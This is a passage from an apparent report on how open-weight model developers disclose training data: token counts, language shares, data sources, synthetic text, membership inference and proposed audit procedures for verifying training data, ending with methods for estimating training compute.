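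Totals have grown within some families. DeepSeek more than doubled its total between V3 and V4, and because the tokenizer hardly changed, most of the increase must come from training on more text. But newer models do not always train on more tokens. Motif 3 and A.X K2 have smaller totals than Llama 3.1.

Token counts qualified by "roughly" or "approximately" are usually precise enough, because a rounding error of a few per cent rarely matters. "More than" and "up to" are less informative because they give a limit on only one side. Alibaba described the dataset for Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, as containing "up to 18 trillion tokens", so it is unclear whether every model in the family trained on that much. "More than 32T" gives only a minimum, but DeepSeek also provides a figure for each model.

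A launch announcement may not be the best place to look for a total token count. When Kimi announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, it left the details of training to a technical report. Amazon (2026) opened its announcement of Ergo, an open-weight model released in December, with test scores, speed and cost. News coverage may describe training in other units. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. Converting that to a token count would require several assumptions about how the chips performed.

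### What a token count can support

A token count is good evidence of the rough scale of pretraining. Most of the ambiguities above change a total by less than a third, and even the choice between 15 and 30.5 trillion for Kimi K2.5 changes it only by a factor of about two. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's total is four times A.X K2's, which differences in counting are very unlikely to explain. But a difference of 10% or 20% between two models could easily come from how the developers counted.

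The right figure for estimating training compute is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, counted with its own tokenizer. Converting that count to bytes would make the estimate worse, because compute depends on the number of tokens, however much text each contains. For a model trained from an earlier one, such as K2.5, the estimate should also include the tokens the earlier model processed.

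A token count is much weaker evidence of data quality. The Soofi team could have avoided some repetition by including medium-quality web pages, which would have added unique tokens, but it chose to repeat better text instead. A ranking of datasets by unique tokens would have favored the version the team rejected.

A token total also doesn't show what the text contained, and small amounts can matter. Soofi S's second-phase data included about 3.3 billion tokens of paraphrased questions from the training sections of 25 standard tests. Droste and colleagues disclose that four of these sets were affected by contamination, in which material from a test itself gets into the training data and can inflate the model's score. The whole collection is about 0.01% of the 27 trillion tokens, far too little to show up in a rounded total.

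## Language mix

Only two of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit included an adequate breakdown of their training text by language. Developers are more likely to give the number of languages or a single percentage for all non-English text. Readers can't tell from either figure how much of the text was in a particular language, such as Welsh or Thai.

### How developers calculate a language share

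Web pages rarely carry a reliable language label, so developers run a language-identification program, which guesses each document's language and gives a confidence score. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used a program called fastText with a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The result was 89.70% English and 8.38% "unknown", which includes programming code. The other 26 languages in the table total only 1.9%, and the largest of them, German, has 0.17%. Without the unknown text, the English share would be nearly 98%.

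Other developers count code separately. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a multilingual model for analysing text, lists code and mathematics separately from languages. English makes up 67% of the model's 6.11 trillion training tokens, or 70% excluding code and mathematics.

Languages that resemble each other are the hardest to identify. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) presents a program that recognises 194 languages and has an extra category for text that is not language. Its developers found that the standard tests were not good enough for closely related languages, so they created new ones for Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, and for the two written forms of Norwegian.

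Labeling mistakes affect small languages most, even if the program that identifies each page's language is accurate overall. If it mislabels one English page in 1,000 as a certain small language, a billion English pages will add a million wrong pages to that language's total. If there are only 100,000 real pages in the language, about 9% of the pages with that label will be correctly labeled.

After identification, developers often change the proportions on purpose, so that the model gets more practice in small languages. A common rule is p ∝ n^α, where n is the amount of text available in a language, p is its share of training, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. In full:

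share of a language = (tokens in that language)^α / sum over all languages of (tokens in each language)^α

With α = 1 the shares stay as they were, and with α = 0 every language gets the same share. Here is an example with three languages:

| Language | Tokens available (billions) | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.5 | Share at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 90% | 70.3% | 56.8% |
| Medium | 90 | 9% | 22.2% | 28.5% |
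| Small | 10 | 1% | 7.4% | 14.7% |

If the developer trains on one trillion tokens with α = 0.5, the model processes 74 billion tokens in the small language. Only 10 billion of those are unique, so the model goes through the same text more than seven times. A published share of 7.4% would be accurate, but readers would also need the number of unique tokens to see how little text there was.

Some developers choose the shares by experiment instead. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), which describes a model for European languages, compares three mixes for the second phase of pretraining by training a smaller model on 80 billion tokens of each. The mix with the least English, 32.5%, did best on two of the three tests, and the developers chose it. The second phase covers only 400 billion tokens. For the smaller EuroLLM-1.7B, the first phase was nine times as long as the second, according to *When Meanings Meet*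 (2026). A language's share in one phase can therefore be a poor guide to its share in the whole run.

### Documents, bytes and tokens

A language's share also depends on the unit of measurement. A hypothetical collection might contain 700,000 English documents averaging 4,000 bytes each, 200,000 Hindi documents averaging 10,000 bytes, and 100,000 Thai documents averaging 12,000 bytes. English would make up 70% of the documents but about 47% of the bytes. Most Hindi and Thai characters take three bytes each, so documents of ordinary length take up many bytes.

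The table converts bytes into tokens using rates from *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured these rates on web text with the tokenizers of Qwen3.8 and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, two Chinese open-weight models.

| Unit | English | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Bytes | 46.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Tokens, with Qwen3.8's tokenizer | 58.7% | 30.5% | 10.8% |
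| Tokens, with MiniMax's tokenizer | 40.4% | 31.3% | 28.3% |

The collection is the same in every row, but the Thai share ranges from 10% to 28%. Qwen3.8's tokenizer averages 10.28 bytes of Thai per token. MiniMax's averages 2.87 because its vocabulary covers Thai poorly and it cuts the text into smaller pieces.

A language's high token share can mean that the tokenizer encodes that language inefficiently. With MiniMax's tokenizer, Amharic averages 1.13 bytes per token and English web text averages 4.68, so the same number of bytes produces about four times as many tokens in Amharic as in English.

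Confusing the units can also change the training data. *TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenizers, built its mix by drawing documents one at a time, choosing each document's language with a probability equal to that language's share of the characters in the source collection. This favored languages with long documents, because document length counted once in the character totals and again in the size of each document drawn. Russian went from 11.8% of the source to 54.2% of the multilingual bytes in the mix.

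Llama 2's language percentages appear to be shares of documents, and *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) treats them that way. The 0.17% for German therefore does not imply that the model was trained on 3.4 billion German tokens (0.17% of its 2 trillion training tokens).

### What developers have published

Meta gave less detail after Llama 2. When it announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that "over 5%" of the data was high-quality non-English text, covering over 30 languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the July report on Llama 3.1, describes 8% of the tokens as multilingual but doesn't break them down by language. Of all tokens, another 50% were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, and 17% code. Excluding mathematics, reasoning and code, the multilingual share is about 14%.

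It is unclear whether the 5% and the 8% describe the same data. They could, since 8% is over 5% and both documents give a total of about 15 trillion tokens. But the report covers the Llama 3.1 models, and Meta increased the non-English share during training, so it is safer to quote each figure only for the release it came with.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the number of languages and dialects in the training data, 119, but not the share of any of them. For the newer Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues found neither a token count nor a technical report.

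*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* names BLOOM and the OLMo models as exceptions to the general lack of information about language mix. It estimates each language's share of Falcon's training data by running a language identification program on about 320 million documents from Falcon's main web dataset. The paper warns that the true mix might differ because Falcon's developers added other sources.

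Even a long table may not describe the final mix. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version of the Swiss model, lists the 40 largest languages in FineWeb-2, a web collection that excludes English. Russian comes first with 605 million documents, or 13.26%. But for 20 of the larger languages, including Russian, the developers then kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents, so the shares in training could be very different from those in the table.

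Some of the best disclosures in 2026 come from small projects. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) gives exact token counts for South African languages, even where they are very low. Afrikaans has about 2.48 billion tokens, or 65% of the training data, while isiNdebele has 818,549, or 0.02%.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, gives the Portuguese and English shares for each of three training stages. The stages add up to about 506 billion tokens, but the stated total is 408 billion. The lower figure is roughly what all 195,000 training steps would total at the last stage's number of tokens per step, so the figures for the earlier stages may describe the data prepared rather than the data processed. The overall Portuguese share of 63% appears to be a simple average of the three stages' percentages, though weighting them by tokens gives nearly the same result, about 62%.

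| Model | Published figure | Can a reader work out tokens per language? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Shares for 27 languages | No, because the shares appear to be of documents |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8% multilingual | Only for all the languages together, about 1.2 trillion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 119 languages and dialects | No |
| Apertus (2025) | Documents and shares for 40 languages in one web collection | Not from the table, which describes the data before filtering |
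| EuroLLM-9B (2025) | 32.5% English in the second phase | For English in that phase, about 130 billion |
| MrBERT (2026) | Tokens for 35 language labels | Yes |
| MzansiLM (2026) | Tokens and shares for each language | Yes |
| Tucano 2 (2026) | Portuguese and English by stage | Approximately, since the totals disagree |

### Why a count of languages is weak evidence

A developer can count languages in several ways, and any of the counts could appear in a headline as the number a model "covers". The program Meta used to identify languages for Llama 3.1 sorts text into 176 of them. Meta's announcement of Llama 3 mentions over 30 languages in the training data, and the Llama 3.1 report describes models that can answer questions in at least eight.

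Text labelled as a particular language may not be in that language. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked 205 collections from five public web datasets, each supposedly in one language or a translation between two. Volunteers read a random sample of up to 100 lines from each. In 87 collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15, no sentence was correct.

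Three of the five datasets contain sentences paired with their translations, so many of those failures were bad translations. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text and are closer to what developers use to train language models. Of their 99 collections, 20 were less than half usable, and seven had no correct sentences. The researchers concentrated on the smallest languages, so these rates are too high for the datasets as a whole.

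Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In a sixth dataset, JW300, 48 of the 417 language codes were for sign languages, but the text under them was in another language, usually English or Spanish. This probably happened because the web pages had videos of sign-language interpreters.

Overall averages hide these problems. On average, 72% of the mC4 sentences were correct when every language counts equally, but 93% were correct when languages are weighted by size, because English and a few other large languages are nearly perfect. Kreutzer and colleagues warned of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages gives a false sense of progress.

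Better language identification software only partly fixes mislabeled data. In the audit, filtering the worst translation data with a stronger program raised the typical share of sentences in the correct languages from 13.8% to 43.9%, but it also removed more than three quarters of the good sentences. The audit is five years old, and newer datasets may well be cleaner. Still, if even a small percentage of English pages are mislabeled as a language with little text online, they can outnumber the real pages in that language.

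Some language labels in MrBERT's otherwise excellent table overlap, a milder form of another problem from the audit. The table lists Serbian, Croatian and Serbo-Croatian separately, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the text was Croatian.

### Inferring the mix from a tokenizer

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a mix that the developer has not published. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer splits a sample of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. Tens of thousands of repetitions produce an ordered list of merges, which comes with the tokenizer.

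Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, noticed that this list contains clues about the sample. Each merged pair must have been the most frequent one at that point, so for every merge:

sum over languages of (share × frequency of the merged pair) ≥ sum over languages of (share × frequency of any other pair)

The shares are unknown, but anyone can estimate the frequencies from public text in each language. Suppose pair A occurs 20 times per 1,000 bytes in English and 5 times in Spanish, while pair B occurs 8 times in English and 14 times in Spanish. If the developer's program merged A first, and e is the English share, then:

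20e + 5(1 − e) ≥ 8e + 14(1 − e)

This gives e ≥ 9/21, so at least about 43% of the sample was English. Other merges set upper limits or tighter lower ones. Public text never matches the developer's sample exactly, so the constraints can conflict. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the language shares that violate the constraints by the smallest total amount.

The method is very accurate under good conditions. In tests on 100 tokenizers with known mixes of ten languages, the typical error works out to about 0.015 percentage points per language, compared with about 12 points for random guesses. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages but measured frequencies on Wikipedia, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points. That is still accurate enough to tell a major language from a minor one, but many languages have shares far below 1.7%.

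A more serious limit is that the method applies to the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 46.6% of the text used to train the tokenizer of Mistral Nemo, a 2024 open-weight model, was not in English. They estimated 28.4% for the tokenizer of Google's first Gemma, although Google described that model's training data as primarily English.

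The language mix of a tokenizer's training text can differ greatly from that of the model's training data, as it does for Llama 3. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. About 48.5% of the text used to learn the added merges was non-English, because Meta was extending the tokenizer to handle more languages. That figure is a very poor estimate of the non-English share of Llama 3's training data. Developers also reuse whole tokenizers. OLMo took its tokenizer from the older GPT-NeoX, so the merge list can't be used to infer anything about OLMo's own data.

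### Inferring the mix from the model

Later methods estimate the language mix from the model itself. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had each model generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, then identified the language of each. They assumed that a model generates text in each language about as often as that language appears in its training data.

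| Source of the text | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | All outside the ten largest web languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public web archive | 43.0% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.9% | 3.1% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

The non-English total for Llama 3.1 is 7.7%, close to Meta's figure of 8%. For Qwen3, English and Chinese account for 96% of the passages. If the training tokens were divided the same way, more than 100 of Qwen3's 119 languages and dialects would share about 1% of the data.

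These percentages are rough. Takase and Honda checked their method against Llama 2's published table using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They got 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of Llama 2, and between 0.61 and 0.71 for three models with public data. So the method puts languages in roughly the right order, but this check does not show that the percentages are accurate. The method also works less well after post-training, with scores of about 0.6 for the chat versions of Llama 2.

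Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate from a model's weights how often it had seen particular tokens in training. A model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the overall size of those numbers tends to change as the token appears in training. They compared single-byte tokens, which the model needs for rare characters, with ordinary tokens whose frequency they could estimate from public text.

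For Qwen3.8 27B, the method's estimate was within a factor of four of a separate estimate from public text. But both estimates rest on an assumed language mix, and the relationship between size and frequency does not hold for very common tokens. The method can distinguish tokens that were absent from a model's training data from tokens that appeared often, but it cannot yet produce a breakdown by language.

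### What tokens per language would add

Token counts for each language would let someone choosing a model for Irish speakers rule out any trained on almost no Irish text. A regulator could use them to check whether a developer who advertises 24 languages trained on a meaningful amount of each. Takase and Honda found that models' knowledge of Japanese culture depended on how much computation went into training on Japanese text, so the counts also have some bearing on what a model can do.

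Percentages alone are less useful than token counts, especially when languages below a cut-off can be left out. Only eight of the 35 language labels in *MrBERT* reach 1%, the level at which the Transparency Index requires developers to report a language's share. Irish makes up 0.01%, but that is 638 million tokens, far more than the whole isiNdebele collection. The EU's template for summaries of training data has a field for languages, which would be much more informative with token counts.

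Even specialists currently have to guess at language mixes that developers don't publish. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates that Llama 3.2 trained on about 100 billion tokens in each of seven languages, by dividing 8% of 9 trillion tokens equally among them. The 8% matches the figure for Llama 3.1 and may come from there. The equal split is also doubtful, since Takase and Honda's estimates for Llama 3.1 differ widely between languages. For SmolLM3, the researchers could instead calculate the tokens per language from configuration files that the model's developers had published.

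Even so, the count for Irish would include machine translations and English pages mislabeled as Irish. Developers could partly address this by publishing 100 random lines for each language beside the count. Readers would not always need to know the language to judge these lines. In one dataset that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, volunteers who didn't speak a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable.

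## Data sources

Developers of open models disclose the sources of their training text at four levels of detail. Some give only a general phrase, some give shares by category, some name sources and give their shares, and some release a corpus that anyone can download. Meta's Llama models include examples of the first three.

### From a general phrase to named sources

The Llama 2 report is an example of the lowest level. Touvron and colleagues describe the corpus as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that includes nothing from Meta's own products. They say they tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources, but they don't name any of the sites or sources. According to *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Meta was still calling its data "a new mix" of public internet text for Llama 3.3.

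"Publicly available" means only that someone could obtain the text, whether or not its author agreed. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first Llama, applies the phrase to The Pile, a collection that included a set of books called Books3. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Books3 as torrented books, some of them still in copyright.

The second level gives shares by category. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* divides Llama 3.1's data into only four categories. One of them, code, makes up 17%, or about 2.7 trillion tokens. But a reader can't tell whether that code came from public repositories, a licensed collection or an AI model.

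Category names can also mislead. In *K2-Horizon*, the "web" category includes rewritten pages and question-and-answer pairs that AI models generated from web pages. About three quarters of the text its developers kept from Nvidia's public web datasets is synthetic.

The first Llama reached the third level, with a list of sources and their shares. The paper also gives the number of passes over each source, so readers can estimate how much text each one contained:

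tokens in a source = share × 1.4 trillion ÷ number of passes

| Source | Share of training | Passes | Tokens in the source (billions, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public web archive | 67.0% | 1.10 | 853 |
| C4, a filtered dataset made from Common Crawl | 15.0% | 1.06 | 198 |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 98 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 26 |
| Books (Project Gutenberg and Books3) | 4.5% | 2.23 | 28 |
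| arXiv | 2.5% | 1.06 | 33 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 1.03 | 27 |

Llama's training covered Wikipedia and the books more than twice but left out about a third of the code. Other groups used Llama's data recipe to build RedPajama, a public dataset. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) describes Open-LLaMA, a model trained on RedPajama, as an open reproduction of Llama.

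Meta has not published an equivalent list for the later Llama models that Islam and Zaman cover. The first Llama scored 2 on their indicators for how a developer acquired its data, Llama 2 scored 1 and Llama 3.1 scored 0. On data processing, the three models scored 3, 0 and 3. The Llama 3.1 report therefore includes a fair amount about how Meta cleaned the text, but little about where Meta got it.

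### Downloadable corpora

At the fourth level, developers release the corpus and the code that produced it. Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) and Apertus 1.5 are examples. K2 Horizon, a family of six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, followed in September 2026.

A launch announcement does not prove that the data is already online. The university MBZUAI (2026) announced on 3 September that every K2 Horizon model came with its training data and code. But the institute IFM wrote in a model card for the largest version, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that both "will be released". The November technical report links to the five released datasets.

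Besides those five datasets, the corpus includes about 9.4 trillion tokens from other groups' public datasets and about 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text. The developers prepared this data but don't redistribute it, so anyone rebuilding the corpus has to collect it separately, which may become impossible. For example, The Pile went offline after the criticism of Books3, and *FlexOlmo* (2025) used Reddit data that people can no longer download freely because Reddit changed its policy in 2023.

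| Level | Example | Can an outsider search for a particular work? | Can an outsider look for test questions? | Can an outsider rebuild the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General phrase | Llama 2 | No | No | No |
| Category shares | Llama 3.1 | No | No | No, but they can copy the proportions |
| Named sources with shares | Llama 1 | Only in sources that are public in finished form, such as C4 | Only in the same sources | Approximately |
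| Downloadable corpus and code | Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5, K2 Horizon | Yes, in the released parts | Yes, though paraphrases are easy to miss | Yes, while every part remains available |

When a corpus is public, people can find content in it that its users might not expect. C4 contains voter lists and pirated e-books, according to *A Little Leak Will Sink a Great Ship* (2024). *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares a model's answer with all of the model's training data, which for one OLMo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool highlights passages in the answer that also occur in the data and shows the documents that contain them. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document.

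Public training data also lets outsiders look for test questions that the developer left in. The K2 Horizon team searched its data for questions from 208 benchmarks, but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. It removed 88,625 documents from the datasets it had finished cleaning. Anyone who tests the models on a different benchmark should therefore run a new search, which is possible for the released datasets.

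### Why "Common Crawl" is not a full answer

Common Crawl is so large that a developer who names it as a source discloses little about which text a model was trained on. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens. By the calculation above, the first Llama used about 853 billion tokens taken directly from Common Crawl, less than 1% of the archive's present size.

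How developers select that small part matters a great deal, because developers who accurately name Common Crawl as their source can end up with different text. Meta took five snapshots from 2017 to 2020, then removed repeated lines, pages not in English and text that a quality filter scored poorly. It also trained a classifier to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference, and discarded everything else. The K2 Horizon team scored its web pages with three classifiers and ranked each page by its best result, so a page could rank highly by scoring well on only one. *FlexOlmo* starts from a filtered version of Common Crawl and removes news and creative writing from its general web data.

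Even Meta's description of the Llama data has gaps. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus, summarizes that description and notes that it omits the quality filter's threshold. Without the threshold, two teams could follow the same steps and keep different pages. The 15% from C4 is much easier to check because C4 is a finished dataset that anyone can download. Naming the exact version of a finished dataset is far more useful than naming the archive it came from.

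### Text written by other models

Synthetic text makes a model's sources harder to trace. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The new model can then learn facts and phrasing from books or websites that never appear in its own training data. A search of that data for a particular book might find nothing, even though the first model was trained on the book and paraphrased it in its answers.

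About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens for K2 Horizon, a fully open model, are synthetic. To produce 3.18 trillion of these, the developers took questions from public collections and used an AI model to write five deeper follow-ups to each. For each question, they retrieved eight documents from an index of 994 million, then used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write a text based on them, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan.

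Outsiders can read the text and examine the software that produced it. But the text may also draw on what GPT-OSS-120B learned in training, and OpenAI has not released the training data. The full chain of sources is therefore unknown, although the K2 Horizon team disclosed its part.

Naming the model that generated each text still helps, because users of a dataset can't reliably filter it by model otherwise. When the K2 Horizon team used Nvidia's instruction datasets, it removed answers written by Llama models and by a large Qwen2.5 model, probably because of licence terms.

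Synthetic text also makes test contamination harder to detect, because the model that generates it can paraphrase a test question it has seen. The K2 Horizon team searched for matching runs of words, a method they acknowledge misses paraphrases and translations. Even so, the two datasets with the highest contamination rates, 0.026% and 0.017% of documents, were largely synthetic.

For most open-weight models, outsiders can't tell how much of the training text is synthetic or which models generated it. Some developers may not fully know either, because recent web pages include a lot of unlabelled AI writing.

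### Why developers withhold their sources

The most obvious reason not to list data sources is copyright. In July 2023, writers including Sarah Silverman sued Meta, and their complaint cited the passage about Books3 in Meta's Llama paper. Llama 2 came out the same month without a list of sources, though the timing doesn't prove that Meta was responding to the lawsuit. Naming a disputed dataset gives claimants evidence that a general description would not.

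Critics can reply that this is a reason to require disclosure, because authors can't defend their rights if they don't know who used their work. Developers can also reduce the legal risk by choosing different data. The Common Pile, a replacement for The Pile, contains 8 terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text, more than the 4.7 terabytes used to train the first Llama. Its creators have trained two models on it. But Motif 3's training text probably comes to at least 44 terabytes, so an open collection of this size can't yet replace the data that large models use.

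Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it built the dataset. A competitor who knows the final share of each source can skip the experiments needed to find a good mixture. For each of three candidate mixtures, the K2 Horizon team trained 33 small models to predict how a large one would perform. The mixture that did best in a test at 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to do worst at about 31 billion.

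The same experiments suggest that each source's share of the mixture matters less than the methods for producing data. At the largest size, the best of three mixtures had a predicted average benchmark score of 57.4, and the worst had 55.1. The team attributes its largest gains to new and varied data, mostly from its synthetic pipelines. This is only one team's prediction for mixtures of the same sources, but it weakens the case for withholding even a rough breakdown.

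Fully open models can also perform well. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of K2 Horizon, reports better results for that model than for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model of similar size. But the model's developer, a university institute, doesn't have to recover its costs by selling access, so the model's success doesn't show that a company could publish its data without losing money.

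Developers could also disclose their sources confidentially to an auditor. The EU's public-summary rule and California's AB 2013 require some public description, but readers must rely on the developer's word unless someone can verify that description.

### Checking a claim without the developer's help

A released corpus may omit some of the training data or include data the developer never used. The most direct check is to repeat the training, but a full repeat takes as much compute as the original run. With saved checkpoints, others can repeat a short stretch instead and compare the resulting weights. The K2 Horizon team published 380 checkpoints across its six models, along with training logs and code.

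Without the training data, outsiders have only indirect evidence of its sources. Hayase and colleagues estimated the first Llama's data mix from its tokenizer and got a very different mix from the one Meta had published, but a tokenizer can be trained on different text from the model.

Another approach is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Most versions measure how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. But they also predict text well when it is ordinary or resembles something in the training data.

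*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several of these tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models had trained on The Pile, so the right answers were known. In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. The paper attributes this to the size of the dataset and the small number of training passes, which leave little trace of any one text. It also notes that seen and unseen text can be hard to distinguish, since a new article may share many phrases with an old one.

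Stronger tests use reference models, which the tester trains with and without the text in question to see how much difference it makes. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports such a test for models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

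An AUC of 0.7 is too low to support an accusation about a single text. For example, such a test might detect 30% of the texts that were in the training data and wrongly flag 10% of those that were not. If a publisher checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the data, the test will correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 90, so three out of four accusations would be false. Training many reference models also takes a lot of compute, and an outsider who doesn't know the rest of the training data can't make them closely resemble the real model.

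### Proof of training data

The developer can make checking much easier by keeping the right records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of every text and combines the hashes into a single number. That number determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the texts.
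2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives an auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the number and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the texts match it.
5. For each stretch between two checkpoints, the auditor takes about 1% of the texts and tests whether the model remembers them best immediately after that stretch.
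6. The auditor measures how far the weights moved in each stretch, then retrains any stretch that looks suspicious and compares the results.

The first step prevents a developer from inventing a dataset to fit a finished model. Changing a single character in one text would change the order of all the texts.

The fifth step relies on a brief memory effect. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and her co-authors measure it like this:

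memorisation of a text = average prediction error on texts held back from training − prediction error on that text

They also use this effect to estimate how many of the claimed texts a developer left out. The auditor finds the level of improvement that 10% of held-back texts fall below. Suppose that 1% of the texts the model trained on also fall below it. If the developer skipped half the texts in a stretch, 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% of the texts in that stretch would fall below the level. Dividing by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped. For a stretch with no skipped texts, the result would be 0.1.

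The new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For the largest version of the first Llama, which took about 21 days to train on 2,048 GPUs, that would be around 13,000 GPU-hours. Retraining suspicious stretches of the training run would add to that.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They tried four ways of cheating:

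| Deception | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different training runs | The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the earlier texts |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints fail the memory test |
| Claiming texts that the model never saw | The memory test flags the stretch, and retraining can confirm it |
| Adding undisclosed texts | The memory test finds nothing, but retraining can reveal the addition if the auditor picks the right stretch |

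The last deception is the most important for copyright. An auditor can't check whether a model has memorized a text without knowing which text to try, and a modest addition in a few places would probably escape notice. The procedure can therefore give good evidence that a developer used most of the data it declared, but it can't show that a particular book was absent. Choi and colleagues say that it can't yet detect copyright violations, and they describe their tests as an initial proposal with no mathematical guarantee.

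Large training runs are also messier than the experiments. While pretraining its largest model, the K2 Horizon team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times and changed the data mixture partway through. It then averaged four checkpoints to start the next stage. An averaged checkpoint looks much like an invented one, so the developer would have to declare every such step and the auditor would have to reproduce it. The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the text for that stage during training.

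The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using a trusted third party with a legal duty of secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a secure cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor would hold only hashes of the data and weights, and would learn whether the checks passed without seeing the data or weights themselves.

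Small differences between chips can also make an honest rerun produce slightly different weights. Choi and colleagues allow a margin of error for this, which leaves some room for cheating. OPEN-1B's bit-for-bit replay tool needs no such margin, but most open-weight models are released without the data or records it would need.

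## Hardware, training hours and the compute they imply

A developer that fully documents its hardware states the type and number of chips, how long they ran and who supplied them. Readers can estimate training compute from these details and compare the result with an estimate based on the model's size and token count. Few developers of open models publish enough for both estimates.

| Model | Chips | Time | Supplier |
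|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | 30.84 million GPU-hours | Meta's own data centres |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 2.788 million GPU-hours | DeepSeek's own cluster |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 Nvidia B300s | 33 days | Prime Intellect |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These facts are often in different places. For Llama 3.1, Meta's technical report gives the number of chips, and the hours are in the model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. For Trinity Large, Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, lists the chips and the supplier, while the 33-day figure comes from the company's announcement, as The Decoder reported.

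A chip count can also be a maximum. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, but ran part of the training on 8,192. Its 30.84 million GPU-hours must therefore have taken longer than the 78 days they would have taken with all 16,384 chips running throughout.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two methods. The parameter method uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

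training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The hardware method uses the chips instead:

training compute = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

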